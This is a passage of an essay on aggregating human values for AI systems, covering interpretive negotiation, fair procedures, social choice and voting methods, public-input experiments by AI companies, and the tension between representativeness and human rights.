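Some choices mostly affect the person making them, and that person could settle them directly with the system. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) proposes a way to do this. In its example, a person asks a model to make a science-camp poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The model produces bright colours and cartoons, but the person had imagined bold shapes and very little text. Both are reasonable readings of the request.

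At present, the person has to guess what the system misunderstood. Asking it to make a poster "less childish" might change the colours when the problem was the amount of text. Subramonyam and colleagues want the system to show its interpretation: which features are relevant, what each should be like, how they depend on one another, and which matter most. The person could then add a missing feature, rank readability above novelty, or say that the poster should look like something in a children's museum rather than a birthday invitation. The system would update its interpretation before changing the poster.

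This approach would suit the sailor and the zoologist well. A model could show that it is grouping animals by ancestry, and the sailor could ask for them to be grouped by habitat instead. The approach also doesn't require one answer for everybody, which avoids most of the problems with averages.

The interpretation that the system displays is a working summary, and Subramonyam and colleagues don't assume that it faithfully reveals the model's internal state. A user could therefore correct the summary without changing the underlying representation. Negotiation also leaves out everyone who isn't in the conversation. The philosopher Jason Millar imagines a car that must either hit a child who has run in front of it or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger. He compares this to end-of-life decisions, which doctors don't make without the patient's consent, and argues that engineers shouldn't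 decide for the passenger. But a patient who refuses treatment risks only their own life, while a passenger who chooses to stay on course endangers a child who hasn't consented.

### Fair procedures when people disagree

People with different values need some way to make shared choices. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that we should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair, rather than try to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. He reasons that even if there is a true theory, people will still disagree about which it is after honest reflection. Anyone who built their preferred theory into a powerful system would be imposing it on people who had reasonable grounds to reject it.

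He considers several ways to find them. One is to look for values that people already share, though for different reasons, and he thinks human rights may qualify. Another uses Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, under which people choose principles without knowing what position they will have in society. A third is to combine people's actual views by voting or another method of *social choice*.

The veil of ignorance works rather well in the pedestrian case. Chan and colleagues assigned people roles at random, and the roles changed their answers. Someone who didn't know whether they would be in the car or in front of it would have no reason to favour either position and would have to consider both. Two fair-minded people could still disagree about how much inconvenience a small reduction in risk is worth, so the veil doesn't produce a number, but it stops people from disagreeing just because each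 favours their own role.

The usual objection to Gabriel's approach is that fairness is itself a moral idea. Someone who believes that a sacred text settles how people should live may see no reason to bargain with unbelievers about it, and the approach can't be neutral between that person and everyone else. It still seems defensible, because the alternative is to let whoever builds the system decide by default, but the choice of a fair procedure needs its own defence.

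### Counting votes

In 2024, Vincent Conitzer and others argued that developers should use social choice theory when they train models on feedback from people who disagree. Their case is strong, because developers already combine people's views whenever they train on many raters, and most do so without choosing a method. Anand Siththaranjan and others showed in 2023 that when raters differ in ways the training data doesn't record, standard training ranks answers roughly as a *Borda count* does, where an answer gets a point each time a voter ranks it above another.

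Standard training can favour a different answer from the one that would win a majority vote. Suppose 60 raters rank three answers A, B, C, and 40 rank them B, C, A. A majority puts A first. But if an answer gets two points for each first place and one for each second place, A gets 60 × 2 = 120 points and B gets 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140. Standard training would tend to favour B. That might be the better choice, since nobody ranks B last, while 40 people rank A last. The developer should still know that using standard training involves a choice between these ways of counting preferences.

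The theory also shows that no method is ideal. Suppose a forum has to decide whether to remove insulting comments, put a warning label on them, or leave them up, and its users form three equal groups. The first group prefers removing them, then labelling them, then leaving them up. The second prefers labelling, then leaving up, then removing. The third prefers leaving up, then removing, and ranks labelling last because it finds labels patronising. Two-thirds of users prefer removing to labelling, two-thirds prefer labelling to leaving up, and two-thirds prefer leaving up to removing, so whichever option the forum chooses, a majority would prefer another.

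In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this problem extends beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no method of combining everyone's rankings into one group ranking can always meet a few modest conditions. These include respecting unanimous preferences, letting no single person dictate the result, and ranking any two options based only on how people rank those two.

Many choices are simpler than this. The penalty for missing a pedestrian lies on a single scale, and people will mostly prefer settings closer to their ideal one. When they do, the median setting beats every other in a majority vote. The median is also hard to manipulate. If five people want penalties of 10, 20, 20, 50 and 100, the mean is 40 and the median is 20. If the last person exaggerates and asks for a million, the mean rises to about 200,000, but the median is still 20.

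### What happened when companies asked

Companies have tried public input on a small scale. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The organisers kept the proposals that had support across groups with different opinions, edited them, and trained a model on the result. About half of the ideas overlapped with the principles Anthropic already used. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well in language and mathematics.

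This shows that a company can turn public input into a working model without losing much. It is less clear that the public decided anything contentious. Proposals that divided people, such as one to have the chatbot prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, dropped out because they lacked support across the groups. People at the company still have to decide how the model behaves when such questions come up.

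In 2024, Oliver Klingefjord and others tried to deal with divisive questions directly by asking 500 Americans what a chatbot should consider when, for example, someone wants advice about an abortion. They then asked which of the suggested considerations would be wiser in that person's situation. About 89% thought the outcome was fair, even if their own suggestion had not won. This is encouraging, but it is easier to feel that a process was fair after one session than to live with its results.

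In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in various countries to compare answers to sensitive questions, then checked their preferences against its Model Spec. Their preferences mostly matched it. Where they didn't, OpenAI made the final decision, changing some passages and leaving others alone.

These trials were about what a chatbot should do or say. Unusually, Chan and colleagues surveyed the public about how a machine should sort what it sees, and this was the question for which people most needed to see the consequences. An assembly of randomly chosen citizens, with time to question engineers and look at the missed pedestrians, could presumably do better than an online survey with sliders, but it would be too slow and expensive to use for more than a few of any model's categories.

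### When representation conflicts with rights

A fair vote can still produce an unfair rule, and *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) looks for this conflict in language models. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia gave World Values Survey questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3, BLOOM and Qwen, and measured how closely each model's answers matched those of people in WEIRD countries. Three language models then judged whether each answer violated any article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or of three regional charters, from South-East Asia, the Arab world and Africa.

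The less WEIRD models, such as BLOOM and Qwen, gave more culturally varied answers. They were also 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that violated human rights, especially on gender and equality. For instance, some models agreed that "a husband should always know where his wife is".

The evidence is fairly weak because the gap is small, the five models differ in many other ways, and all of them are now old. Three of them, GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, also served as the judges. The judges' verdicts were right in 91% of the cases people checked. Random errors would make a real gap look smaller, so a true difference of 4 percentage points would appear as about 3.3. But if the judges misread unfamiliar answers as violations more often than familiar ones, they could create a gap where none exists. Also, a model's agreement with a statement about husbands doesn't show that most people in any country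 agree with it.

The worry doesn't depend on these five models, since majorities have supported slavery. Making a model more representative and making it respect rights are separate goals, and a developer who pursues only the first may lose some of the second. It therefore seems right to set some limits before anyone votes. OpenAI already does this in its *Model Spec* (2025), where the section on red lines begins by calling human safety and human rights "paramount". Mowshowitz reports that the red lines did not change in October 2026. But a company can rewrite its own red lines, which makes them a weaker protection than a law.

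Critics may reply that human rights are a Western standard too, so using them to limit everyone else's votes brings back the original bias. The Universal Declaration had broad support among the UN's 58 members in 1948, including African, Asian and Latin American states, but most of Africa was then under colonial rule and had no say. A reasonable response is to check answers against the regional charters as well. A limit that appears in all four documents is hard to dismiss as the preference of one culture, and it comes close to the shared values that Gabriel hoped to find.

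Such limits should apply to how a model treats people, not to everything it can represent. If most men in a country would agree with the statement about husbands, a simulator should still predict that they will. If a woman in that country asks an assistant whether she has to tell her husband where she is going, she needs to know what people around her are likely to think, and perhaps what the law says. The assistant shouldn't tell her that the majority is right.
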